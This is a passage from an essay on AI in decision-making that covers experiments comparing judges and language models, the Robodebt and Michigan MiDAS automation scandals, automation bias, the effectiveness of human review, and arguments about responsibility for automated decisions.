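In February 2023 a diversity office at Vanderbilt University emailed students about a mass shooting at Michigan State University. The office called for a caring community and disclosed at the bottom of the email that it had paraphrased the text from ChatGPT. Students were angry, and the office apologised. Few would have minded the same wording from a dean. The limit here is normative, because a better text would not have removed the objection.

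The James poll was different because readers don't expect a news page's layout to express care. An editor who decided against a poll would have sent the family no message, and what the family needed was for the question not to appear. The finding that people value human sympathy is a good reason not to automate condolences, but it is little evidence of whether software can learn to avoid intruding on a grieving family.

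### A war crimes appeal

Experiments on courts can test whether feeling for someone changes a decision, which surveys about kind messages cannot. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Emotional Influences on Judges*, the trial lawyer Clarence Darrow thought his main job was to make the jury like his client. People expect judges to resist such feelings, especially when they interpret the law.

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international war crimes tribunal. Each judge saw one of four versions of the file. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways that had no legal relevance, and a precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the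 defendant.

They were wrong. The precedent, which was weak, had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. With about sixteen judges per defendant, that is a difference of about seven decisions, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger, though chance alone is unlikely to explain it. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like.

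*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on the same case. The students did the opposite of the judges. For *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students.

| Who decided | Did the precedent affect decisions? | Did sympathy affect decisions? |
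|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | Not detectably | Strongly |
| Law students | Strongly | Not detectably |
| GPT-4o | Strongly | Not detectably |

GPT-4o and the students both followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. The students can feel, so a lack of emotion does not explain why they did this. The same behaviour in GPT-4o is therefore no evidence for the first step of the argument from empathy.

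Another possible explanation is that models learn from the "official story" of the law, the formal reasoning in judges' published opinions, and not from what actually influences their decisions. Eric Posner suggested this in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The war crimes experiment supports his explanation, since the judges left sympathy out of their written reasons. A model trained on millions of such opinions would learn that judges do not mention liking a defendant. Law students also learn mostly from opinions, which may be why they and the model behaved alike.

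This is also a problem for the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's proposal in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that if a program can write persuasive legal arguments as well as a lawyer, the same technology could produce AI judges that people should accept as no less reliable than human ones. But an opinion can be persuasive without revealing what decided the case.

### Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's next paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). In that experiment, 61 federal judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a dispute over a car accident. Some had to use a traditional rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to use a looser standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman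 and Spamann also varied where the accident had happened and which party was more sympathetic.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, under both the rule and the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did too, but some other models made errors. The judges reportedly chose correctly 52% of the time. Guessing between the two states would give about 50%, so the judges' decisions had little connection with the law as the researchers understood it.

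This result has almost nothing to do with sympathy, although it looks like a stronger version of the war crimes result. Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. They did find some bias towards plaintiffs in general, according to the summary they supplied for Lutzi's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023). Most of the judges' departures from the law therefore had causes other than mercy or manipulation by a sad story. Posner said in his lecture that some judges made factual or legal mistakes.

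Posner and Saran, like Klerman and Spamann before them, counted any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge applying a loose standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. That explanation applies less to departures from the traditional rule. GPT-5's training data may also have included the experiment, whose results had been public for years. Even if it did not, a perfect score on one technical question would be weak evidence about disputes in which the law is unsettled or witnesses disagree.

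### Whether being unmoved is a fault

GPT-4o followed precedent, but in passages quoted in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. They add that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who thinks experienced judges are better than students should conclude that GPT-4o was worse than the judges.

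Experienced judges may be better than students at most things, such as managing a trial or spotting a lie, but worse at ignoring whether they like the defendant. The comparison with students shows that something changes between law school and the bench. The change could be wisdom, but it could also be habit, or confidence that nobody will overrule them.

Other experiments make it harder to interpret judges' response to likeable defendants as mercy. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) had 299 judges from seven countries decide an international criminal appeal and set a prison sentence. The effect of precedent was again barely detectable, and probably smaller than that of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics. The judges also responded to an *anchor*, an arbitrary number in the file that pulls later estimates towards it. Such a number doesn't justify a longer sentence,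 so if the same judges respond to both anchors and likeable defendants, some of what looks like mercy may be suggestibility.

Rachlinski, a law professor, and Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, reviewed research on judges. They consider judges excellent decision-makers on the whole, but report that judges rule more favourably for sympathetic litigants and for those who share their demographic characteristics. This is the partiality that Bloom describes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, similarly concludes that judges give too much weight to highly salient information, which a moving life story is.

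Sympathy may be especially harmful when a judge is deciding what a law means. In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Wistrich, Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie describe an experiment in which judges decided whether pasting a false visa into a genuine passport counted as forgery. They were more likely to say it did if the defendant was a hired killer than if he was a father trying to earn money for his sick daughter. But the meaning of "forgery" cannot depend on who pasted the visa. A judge who broadens the definition to convict the killer may set a precedent for convicting someone like the father.

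Other legal questions do leave room for a person's circumstances. The clearest example is sentencing, where the law may allow a court to consider whether a defendant has young children. A system that ignored such circumstances in sentencing would be making an error even by a formalist's standard. Equity, in Aristotle's sense, requires a judge to notice when the legislator would have wanted an exception, and she can do that without liking the person who benefits.

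Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge, describes another way for a judge to respond to a harsh result. If binding law compels a decision she thinks is bad, she says she will "hold my nose and do it". But she may add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. Before ruling, she warns the lawyers that they may regret going on and suggests they settle. Her concern for the people in the case affects almost every part of how she handles it, but not who wins. The experiments could not have detected these warnings and suggestions, because the judges in them worked from documents, with no lawyers present.

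A system unmoved by sympathy is not necessarily harsh. In a mock trial at the University of North Carolina, a jury of AI models acquitted a teenager in a case based on a real one. According to the defence lawyer quoted in UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial*, the judge in the real case had "convicted quickly". An appeal court upheld the conviction. One mock trial cannot establish which verdict was right, but the AI jury's was better for the defendant.

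In the war crimes appeal, being unmoved was closer to a remedy than an error, because the researchers had varied features that should not have affected the outcome. This does not justify a system that is unmoved in every case. The James poll went wrong because the process took no account of facts about the family that mattered a great deal. A good decision-maker has to tell these situations apart, and a tendency to feel sympathy is not enough to do this.

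### Can prompting make a model merciful?

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the facts that made the defendant sympathetic but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of their abstract says these attempts had "little success", and the October revision says they had none.

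The experiment does not prove a permanent limit, though some people think it does. A prompt changes a model's instructions but not the network, and a model that resists one set of instructions may behave differently after further training. GPT-4o could evidently identify the sympathetic facts about the defendant but was not disposed to give them weight. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran published a summary of their paper that attributes the model's formalism to its architecture and suggests that AI "by its nature" cannot replicate human judgement. Their experiment supports neither claim. The language model Claude wrote the summary at their request, and they edited it only lightly.

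*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides better evidence from six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where following a rule conflicted with doing justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, while people balanced the two. Prompting the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

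The models relied completely on justice when told to, so this result counts against the idea that they cannot take justice into account. They struggled to combine justice with law when nobody had told them how much weight to give each. Three models released in 2024 and 2025 had this shortcoming, but that is not evidence that every later model will have it.

In other experiments, models have responded to characters' personal qualities without being asked to. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models for two human biases. One is the virtuous victim effect, a tendency to see people as morally better because someone has wronged them. The other is the halo effect, in which one admirable quality improves an observer's view of everything else about a person. The models showed a stronger virtuous victim effect than people and a weaker halo effect, though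 results varied between models and from run to run.

Assigning a model a different role can also change how it responds. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models played jurors with varied backgrounds and read emotional statements by defendants in controversial cases. The simulated jurors stuck to their early impressions, and their ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. An emotional statement could help or hurt the defendant. The simulation left out cross-examination and jury deliberation, so it does not show how a real jury would behave. But a model that imitates biased jurors in one experiment and follows precedent strictly in another is not inherently unable to respond to sympathy.

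A developer who wanted a more merciful model could train one on court cases, but published opinions would be poor material because judges leave out much of what influenced them. The training data would need to record the litigants' circumstances as well as the outcomes. A model trained on those records could learn when judges show mercy, but it could also learn to reserve mercy for people who resemble the judges. The developer would have to decide which patterns to keep.

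## Human review as a safeguard

After a failure like the James poll, the usual advice is to have a person review the system's output. This works only if the reviewer notices the error, has the time and authority to stop it, and makes a better decision than the system would alone. A company can hire reviewers without meeting any of these conditions.

Two government programs show how much harm can follow when an agency takes people out of a process. Neither used modern AI.

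### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a recipient earns each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services compared recipients' own declarations with what employers had told the tax office. If the figures differed a lot, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment.

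Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the department treated the tax office's income figure as evidence of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. If the recipient didn't reply, or gave no adequate explanation, software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period, often a whole year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for ten fortnights and honestly claimed benefits in the other 16, when she earned nothing. The software would spread her A$10,000 over 26 fortnights, at about A$385 each. If the benefit shrank once income passed A$300, she would appear to have been overpaid in all 16.

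*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's repost of the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, describes how thoroughly the department removed its staff from the process. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, the number of files it had once reviewed in a year. It deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

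Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. It wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reported. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission also concluded that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm.

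That conclusion needs some care, because people had noticed the fault before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. In 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran a manual version of the scheme, using the same tax data to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond. An officer could have confirmed that the sums were right and still sent someone an unlawful debt. The old process had protected people because the officer's job was to find out what recipients had actually earned.

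For automated decisions, the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a clear way for people to seek a review, plain-language explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. One expert who read the scheme's averaging rule could have found a fault that thousands of officers checking individual letters might have missed.

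### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The program followed fixed chains of questions. It made a finding of fraud if a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of one of the resulting lawsuits.

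MiDAS also averaged income. If an employer did not report a claimant's earnings week by week, the program spread the quarterly total equally over 13 weeks, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained. Someone who earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $300 in every week she claimed benefits.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

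| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an earlier review of some of the cases had found 93% of them wrong, a figure still widely quoted. The final figures are more useful because they include cases that staff had handled. The error rate was roughly half as high when an investigator was involved, but the investigators may not be the reason, because the agency did not refer cases at random. If it sent them the cases with the best evidence of fraud, fewer of those cases would have been reversed even if the investigators had done nothing.

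The agency also later reversed almost 10,000 findings that staff had helped make. Partway through the review of these cases, the use of averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Another 15% came after reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator might have done the first time. Across the whole review, most claimants whose findings were reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

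In August 2015 the agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases. A lawyer for the claimants told Metro Times that the agency still applied many of the same abusive standards, now "through individuals rather than a computerized system". He was suing the state, but the reversals in cases that staff had handled make his complaint plausible.

Better models alone would not have prevented either scandal. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* describes Robodebt's automation as a rigid set of business rules. A more capable program dividing the same total by 26 would have got the same answer. A modern language model might have warned officials that averaging was unreliable, but in Australia their own lawyers had already warned them.

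### Instructions to check

In 2026 the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat and its sister paper Ilta-Sanomat reported that drones that came down in south-eastern Finland were from Russia. At least one was Ukrainian, and Ukraine apologised. An AI tool that filters press releases had wrongly inferred that a defence ministry release concerned Russia. Jussi Orell, editor-in-chief of another Finnish paper, writes in *Tekoäly yleistyy myös toimitustyössä* that the papers' instructions required a check, but nobody had checked the release or the story based on it. The mistake was online for only a few minutes, but a false report of Russian drones is serious in a country that borders Russia.

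Orell blames the people whose process broke down, which is fair. But a company that has written "a journalist checks everything" in its guidelines may believe its system is monitored even on a busy day when it is not.

Press Gazette, a British trade publication, keeps a list of such failures. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) includes a quotation that The New York Times attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre, which was an AI-generated summary of his views in words he had not used. An article on the website Space Daily began with a chatbot's statement that it had "all the verified sources" it needed and would now write the article. Anyone who read the first sentence before publication should have caught the mistake.

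Many of Tobitt's other cases could have survived a careful reading. The Mississippi Free Press ran an AI-written column by an author who did not exist, and noticed the problem only when the name on the invoice didn't match. Business Insider withdrew two first-person essays by "Margaux Blanchard" that appeared to be AI-written, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. An editor who checks grammar, tone and plausibility will find little to object to in such work, and checking that the writer exists is a separate task. The list also can't be used to measure how often editors catch errors, because it mostly leaves out the ones they stopped.

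Human review is a safeguard only if the person who notices an error can stop it. Journalists at The Washington Post complained about errors in its AI-generated podcasts, TheWrap reports, but the paper continued the project and described it as normal product development. In Australian aged care, an assessor meets the person who needs help and enters the details into a program that calculates the support package. The assessor cannot override the result, according to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026). Without that power, the assessor's involvement is not human review in the strict sense.

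### Automation bias

Reviewers who have time and authority may still miss errors because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that usually alerted them to problems. When the aid did not flag a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about two-thirds followed the recommendation, although the gauges contradicted it.

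Automation bias affects experts too. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80% and 20%. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

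Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a small randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had recently completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, which covered why they might need to ignore its advice. Half received advice from ChatGPT that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases. These doctors were free to ignore the advice, but they scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received advice without the errors.

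### Does oversight have to prove itself?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that tell governments how people should oversee algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and knowing when to overrule it. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm, because officials can say that a person has the last word. That person may then take the blame for a fault in the algorithm's design.

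Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to provide evidence that its planned oversight works, before using it. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Michigan could have tested its oversight by giving investigators a few hundred findings, including some known to be wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they caught. If they had relied on averaged wages in the test too, they would have caught few.

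When an agency already uses a system, adding a reviewer may be better than waiting for experiments, even if the reviewer is a weak check, because the unchecked system could harm people in the meantime. This argument is less convincing when the agency's reason for introducing the system is that a reviewer will check it.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, provides the broadest evidence on whether people improve on AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, because people rejected too much of the AI's good advice. In another, on identifying birds, people were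 right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

These examples fit a general pattern in which adding the AI tended to help when people were better at the task, and adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better. People who know the subject well can apparently tell when to trust the machine. The pattern weakens the case for permanent human review of every task, because experts often do worse than the machine, as earlier comparisons with statistical formulas showed. But the experiments mostly measured average accuracy in tasks where a person made every decision with the AI's help. A reviewer whose only job is to stop the occasional disastrous output could lower average accuracy slightly and still be worth having.

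### A trial with judges

A much larger trial tested how people use an AI assistant in their ordinary work. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected to Pakistani statutes and judgments, along with six lectures on how to use it and check its answers. The second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course.

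Tailored training greatly increased use of the assistant. Judges who received it logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts than judges in the third group, while those with only general training logged in about 10 more times and sent 25 more prompts. Trained judges also asked the assistant to improve or summarise text more often and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. A judge can quickly see whether an edited version of their own paragraph still means the same thing, but checking an unfamiliar legal claim may take as long as researching it from scratch.

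Districts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. In districts where about a fifth of the judges had been assigned to the first round of tailored training, the estimated increase was 6.3%, and the rate of appeals did not rise. This estimate is less secure than the findings on use, because the court records cover whole districts and only one year after the training. If the entire gain came from the trained judges, each would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases. That would be a large effect for a tool they opened about three times a fortnight.

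Mehmood and colleagues do not report how often judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. Appeals might eventually reveal some that the judges missed, but appeal courts in Pakistan can take years to decide. The trial is therefore good evidence that training can steer people towards tasks they can check, but it does not contradict Qazi's finding that trained people still accept bad advice.

### Better systems, worse reviewers

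Automation bias is a problem for the transitional view because reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves. Suppose a system produces 10,000 items a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Its reviewers catch 70% of the 200 errors, so the company publishes 60. A better system then gets only 0.5% wrong. If reviewers still caught 70%, the company would publish 15 errors. But they now see one error in every 200 items instead of one in 50, and may pay less attention. If they catch only 30%, the company publishes 35. The number of published errors then falls by less than half, even though the system makes only a quarter as many.

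The last column of the table assumes that reviewers spend three minutes on each item, or 500 hours a month in total.

| System's error rate | Errors produced | Share caught | Errors published | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 70% | 60 | 3.6 hours |
| 0.5% | 50 | 70% | 15 | 14 hours |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30% | 35 | 33 hours |

The catch rates in the example are invented, but people do miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Their catch rate therefore fell from 93% to 70%. The example's fall from 70% to 30% is steeper, so it is on the pessimistic side. Published errors still fell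 in the example, which gives some support to the transitional view.

Review can do worse than this if reviewers rewrite items instead of only stopping them. Suppose they also introduce a mistake into 1% of the correct items. With the old system, that adds 98 errors to the 60 they missed, for a total of 158, still fewer than the 200 the company would have published without review. With the better system, they add about 100 errors to the 35 they missed, for a total of about 135, compared with 50 without review.

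An employer can measure and partly counteract the loss of attention by planting errors. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then show the screener whether he spotted them. A publisher could plant false items in the same way, with a safeguard against publishing them. It would learn what share of errors its reviewers catch, and the reviewers would see mistakes often enough to keep looking for them.

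A manager will also be tempted to stop paying for review if each error caught takes 33 hours of work. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the errors are. Catching fifteen misspelled headlines a month is hardly worth 500 hours of review, but catching fifteen false accusations of fraud would be.

### What checking costs

Norway's largest newspaper, VG, uses AI to suggest a headline, search terms and other details for each of roughly 200 new articles a day, and says people still check the results. A second model checks the suggestions, then a journalist does, and sometimes an editor too. Trattner (2026) explains in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* that this spreads the work across the newsroom instead of leaving it to one reviewer.

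Christoph Trattner, a professor in Bergen, asked three news organisations how much time this checking takes, but none had measured it. The regional daily Bergens Tidende gave him estimates for a narrower task, in which AI writes a short version of a reporter's story and the reporter checks it. The check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and an editor then spends a minute or two on the short version. Writing it by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes. The paper's development editor guessed that one short version in ten needs a correction, but said that hallucinations almost never occur.

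Trattner's explanation is convincing, even though his centre receives funding from the paper and its owner, and the figures are one editor's impressions. A reporter who has just finished a story knows what the summary should say, so she can check it quickly. News Corp's team of four had not done the reporting for the thousands of AI-assisted articles they handled each week. If a summary reversed the outcome of a court case, the reporter would probably notice the error at once, but a reviewer who had not been in court would have to look up the outcome.

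The media scholars Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026) call the time spent on checking a "verification tax" in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*. They report that Reuters can publish some financial alerts within six to eight seconds, yet requires journalists to verify any AI-generated claims first. Those few seconds may be long enough to compare one number with a press release, but not to consider whether the number is misleading. Traders notice a wrong figure quickly, but a mistake in a political story can go unnoticed for months.

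In software, the amount of material to check has grown faster than the number of people able to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* each completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

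The company nearly reached its target after ten months, and by then AI had written most of the code. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. People reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, while software reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment.

Yet the company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of its changes afterwards. The reason is not clear from He and colleagues' data. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews may never have caught much. Some faults may also not have surfaced yet. The first two explanations would support cutting human review further. But this company had unusually good conditions for using AI, and software faults that cause a crash are easier to notice than a callous sentence in a news story.

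*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. For a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate dropped below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference. AI-written code can also take longer to review. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code written by people.

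### Software that checks software

If people are too slow or too trusting, a company can have another program do the checking. A program applies the same check to the ten-thousandth item as to the first. At VG and other newsrooms that use VG's system, a second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts in October 2026. That figure does not show how many bad suggestions the second model let through, or how many good ones it rejected.

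A second model is a weaker check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, as models did when they predicted social norms. The most useful checks therefore use information that the first system did not have or use. For example, a program can compare a quotation with the recording or search a court's records for a cited case. A second copy of MiDAS would have confirmed all of the first copy's fraud findings, but a simple program with access to weekly payslips could have corrected many of them.

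Automated checks also change the human reviewer's job. A journalist who knows that a program has already approved a headline has another reason to trust it. She will see fewer errors, but the ones left are those the program missed, and she may miss them too.

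## Responsibility for automated decisions

Even if an agency's software and the checks on it improved until the system made fewer mistakes than any official, some people would still not want it to decide who goes to prison or who gets a benefit, because nobody would answer for its decisions. Their objection is normative, so greater accuracy would not remove it.

### What computers ought not to do

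Joseph Weizenbaum created the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and worried when its users thought it was intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he conceded more to computers than Dreyfus did. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes him as saying that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right, but that "they ought not be given such tasks."

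Joseph Weizenbaum gave two reasons for not giving computers tasks that demand wisdom. The first was that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, which could change. The second was permanent, since he thought computers would always reach such decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". According to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, which someone can program a computer to do, from choosing, which takes judgement and can include emotion.

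Neither reason explains what is wrong with a correct decision that a machine reached in its own way. Weizenbaum had suggested an answer in 1972, when he complained that no human was any longer responsible for what the machine said. The argument from responsibility has four steps:

1. Some decisions exercise power over a person, for example by imprisoning her or refusing her money she needs.
2. Whoever makes such a decision should be able to answer for it to that person, by giving the real reasons, considering her reply and accepting blame for a mistake.
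3. An automated system cannot answer for its decisions.
4. Automated systems should therefore not make such decisions, even if they make fewer mistakes than people.

The philosopher Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, defends a version of this argument for courts. He begins with Plato's contrast between a doctor who treats slaves, prescribing by trial and error and explaining nothing, and a doctor who treats free citizens, explaining the illness, listening to the patient and prescribing only with consent. Even if both prescribed the same medicine, the free patient would receive something more, because his doctor treats him as someone who can understand reasons and act on them.

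Tasioulas argues that a judge can treat a litigant this way because she has committed herself to applying the law and can take responsibility for her ruling. Software cannot consider whether to make such a commitment. He thinks a losing litigant may value having an answerable judge even while believing that the judge got the case wrong. Eugene Volokh disagrees, arguing that a judge's sense of responsibility is useful only because it tends to produce good decisions, so a machine that produced better ones would not need it.

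Tasioulas does not rule out replacing judges with AI. He thinks people should weigh what a litigant loses against gains in speed and consistency for each kind of case. Stern (2024), a judge in New South Wales, reports in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* that most jurisdictions firmly believe AI should not replace judicial decisions, "at least for the present", a qualification that does not commit them to a permanent limit.

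### Two refusals

Anna and Ben apply for the same disability benefit. Their circumstances are identical, and both fall just short of the requirements. An official refuses Anna and a computer system refuses Ben, in identical letters. The official gets 8% of her cases wrong and the system 3%, but both of these refusals are correct. If Ben has a complaint that Anna does not, it cannot be about the result.

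Ben might complain that he has not received the real reason. Tasioulas sets four tests for an explanation: whether one exists, whether the applicant can understand it, whether it justifies the decision, and whether it brought the decision about. One image-recognition program often distinguished wolves from huskies correctly by detecting snow in the picture. A benefits system might similarly refuse Ben because of a pattern in his postcode and work history, and another program might then write him a letter citing the correct rule. Afrouzi makes this objection to AI judges in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, arguing that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's ruling would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not on the kind of rationale people expect from a court.

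The agency could meet this complaint without involving an official. If the benefit has fixed rules, an ordinary program can apply them one at a time and print the step at which Ben's claim failed. Ben would then have the real reason. He could be surer of it than Anna could be of hers, because officials can also give reasons that did not affect their decisions, as the judges in the war crimes experiment apparently did. But if the rules require Ben to have made "reasonable efforts" to find work, nobody can write out all the steps, and the agency would need a system whose real reasons are harder to establish.

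Ben might also want a hearing. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. An agency can give applicants some of the protection of a hearing by showing them their data before it decides, accepting corrections and running the program again. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on the procedures that American law already requires of government.

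If Ben's facts were recorded correctly but the rule produced an absurd result in his case, correcting the record would not help him. He would need to persuade someone with the power to make an exception. A language model might recognise a good argument for an exception, but it could make one only if the agency had authorised it to depart from the rules, and few agencies would want to explain why they had done that.

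Finally, Ben might want someone to blame if the refusal turned out to be wrong. The agency could compensate him and name a senior official responsible for the system. Tasioulas accepts that people answer for a system's design and use, but he calls this responsibility "distal" and thinks it differs from answering to a person for the decision that affects them. The senior official can tell Ben that the system is usually right, but she never considered his claim. Anna's official can say that she read Anna's file and decided to refuse her claim.

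A good institution could therefore give Ben almost everything except a person who considered his case and stands behind the result. People disagree about how much that matters. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a judge might make more mistakes. Huq suspects that this preference may be little more than taste, and that our children may find automated decisions ordinary. He adds that a hearing can be humiliating, since a powerful stranger examines the applicant's failings and may dislike her. Someone ashamed of claiming benefits might prefer the machine.

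A human signature does not guarantee what Ben is missing either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada plan to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, using hearing transcripts and other documents. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would have to revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy, which would give a busy referee a reason to agree.

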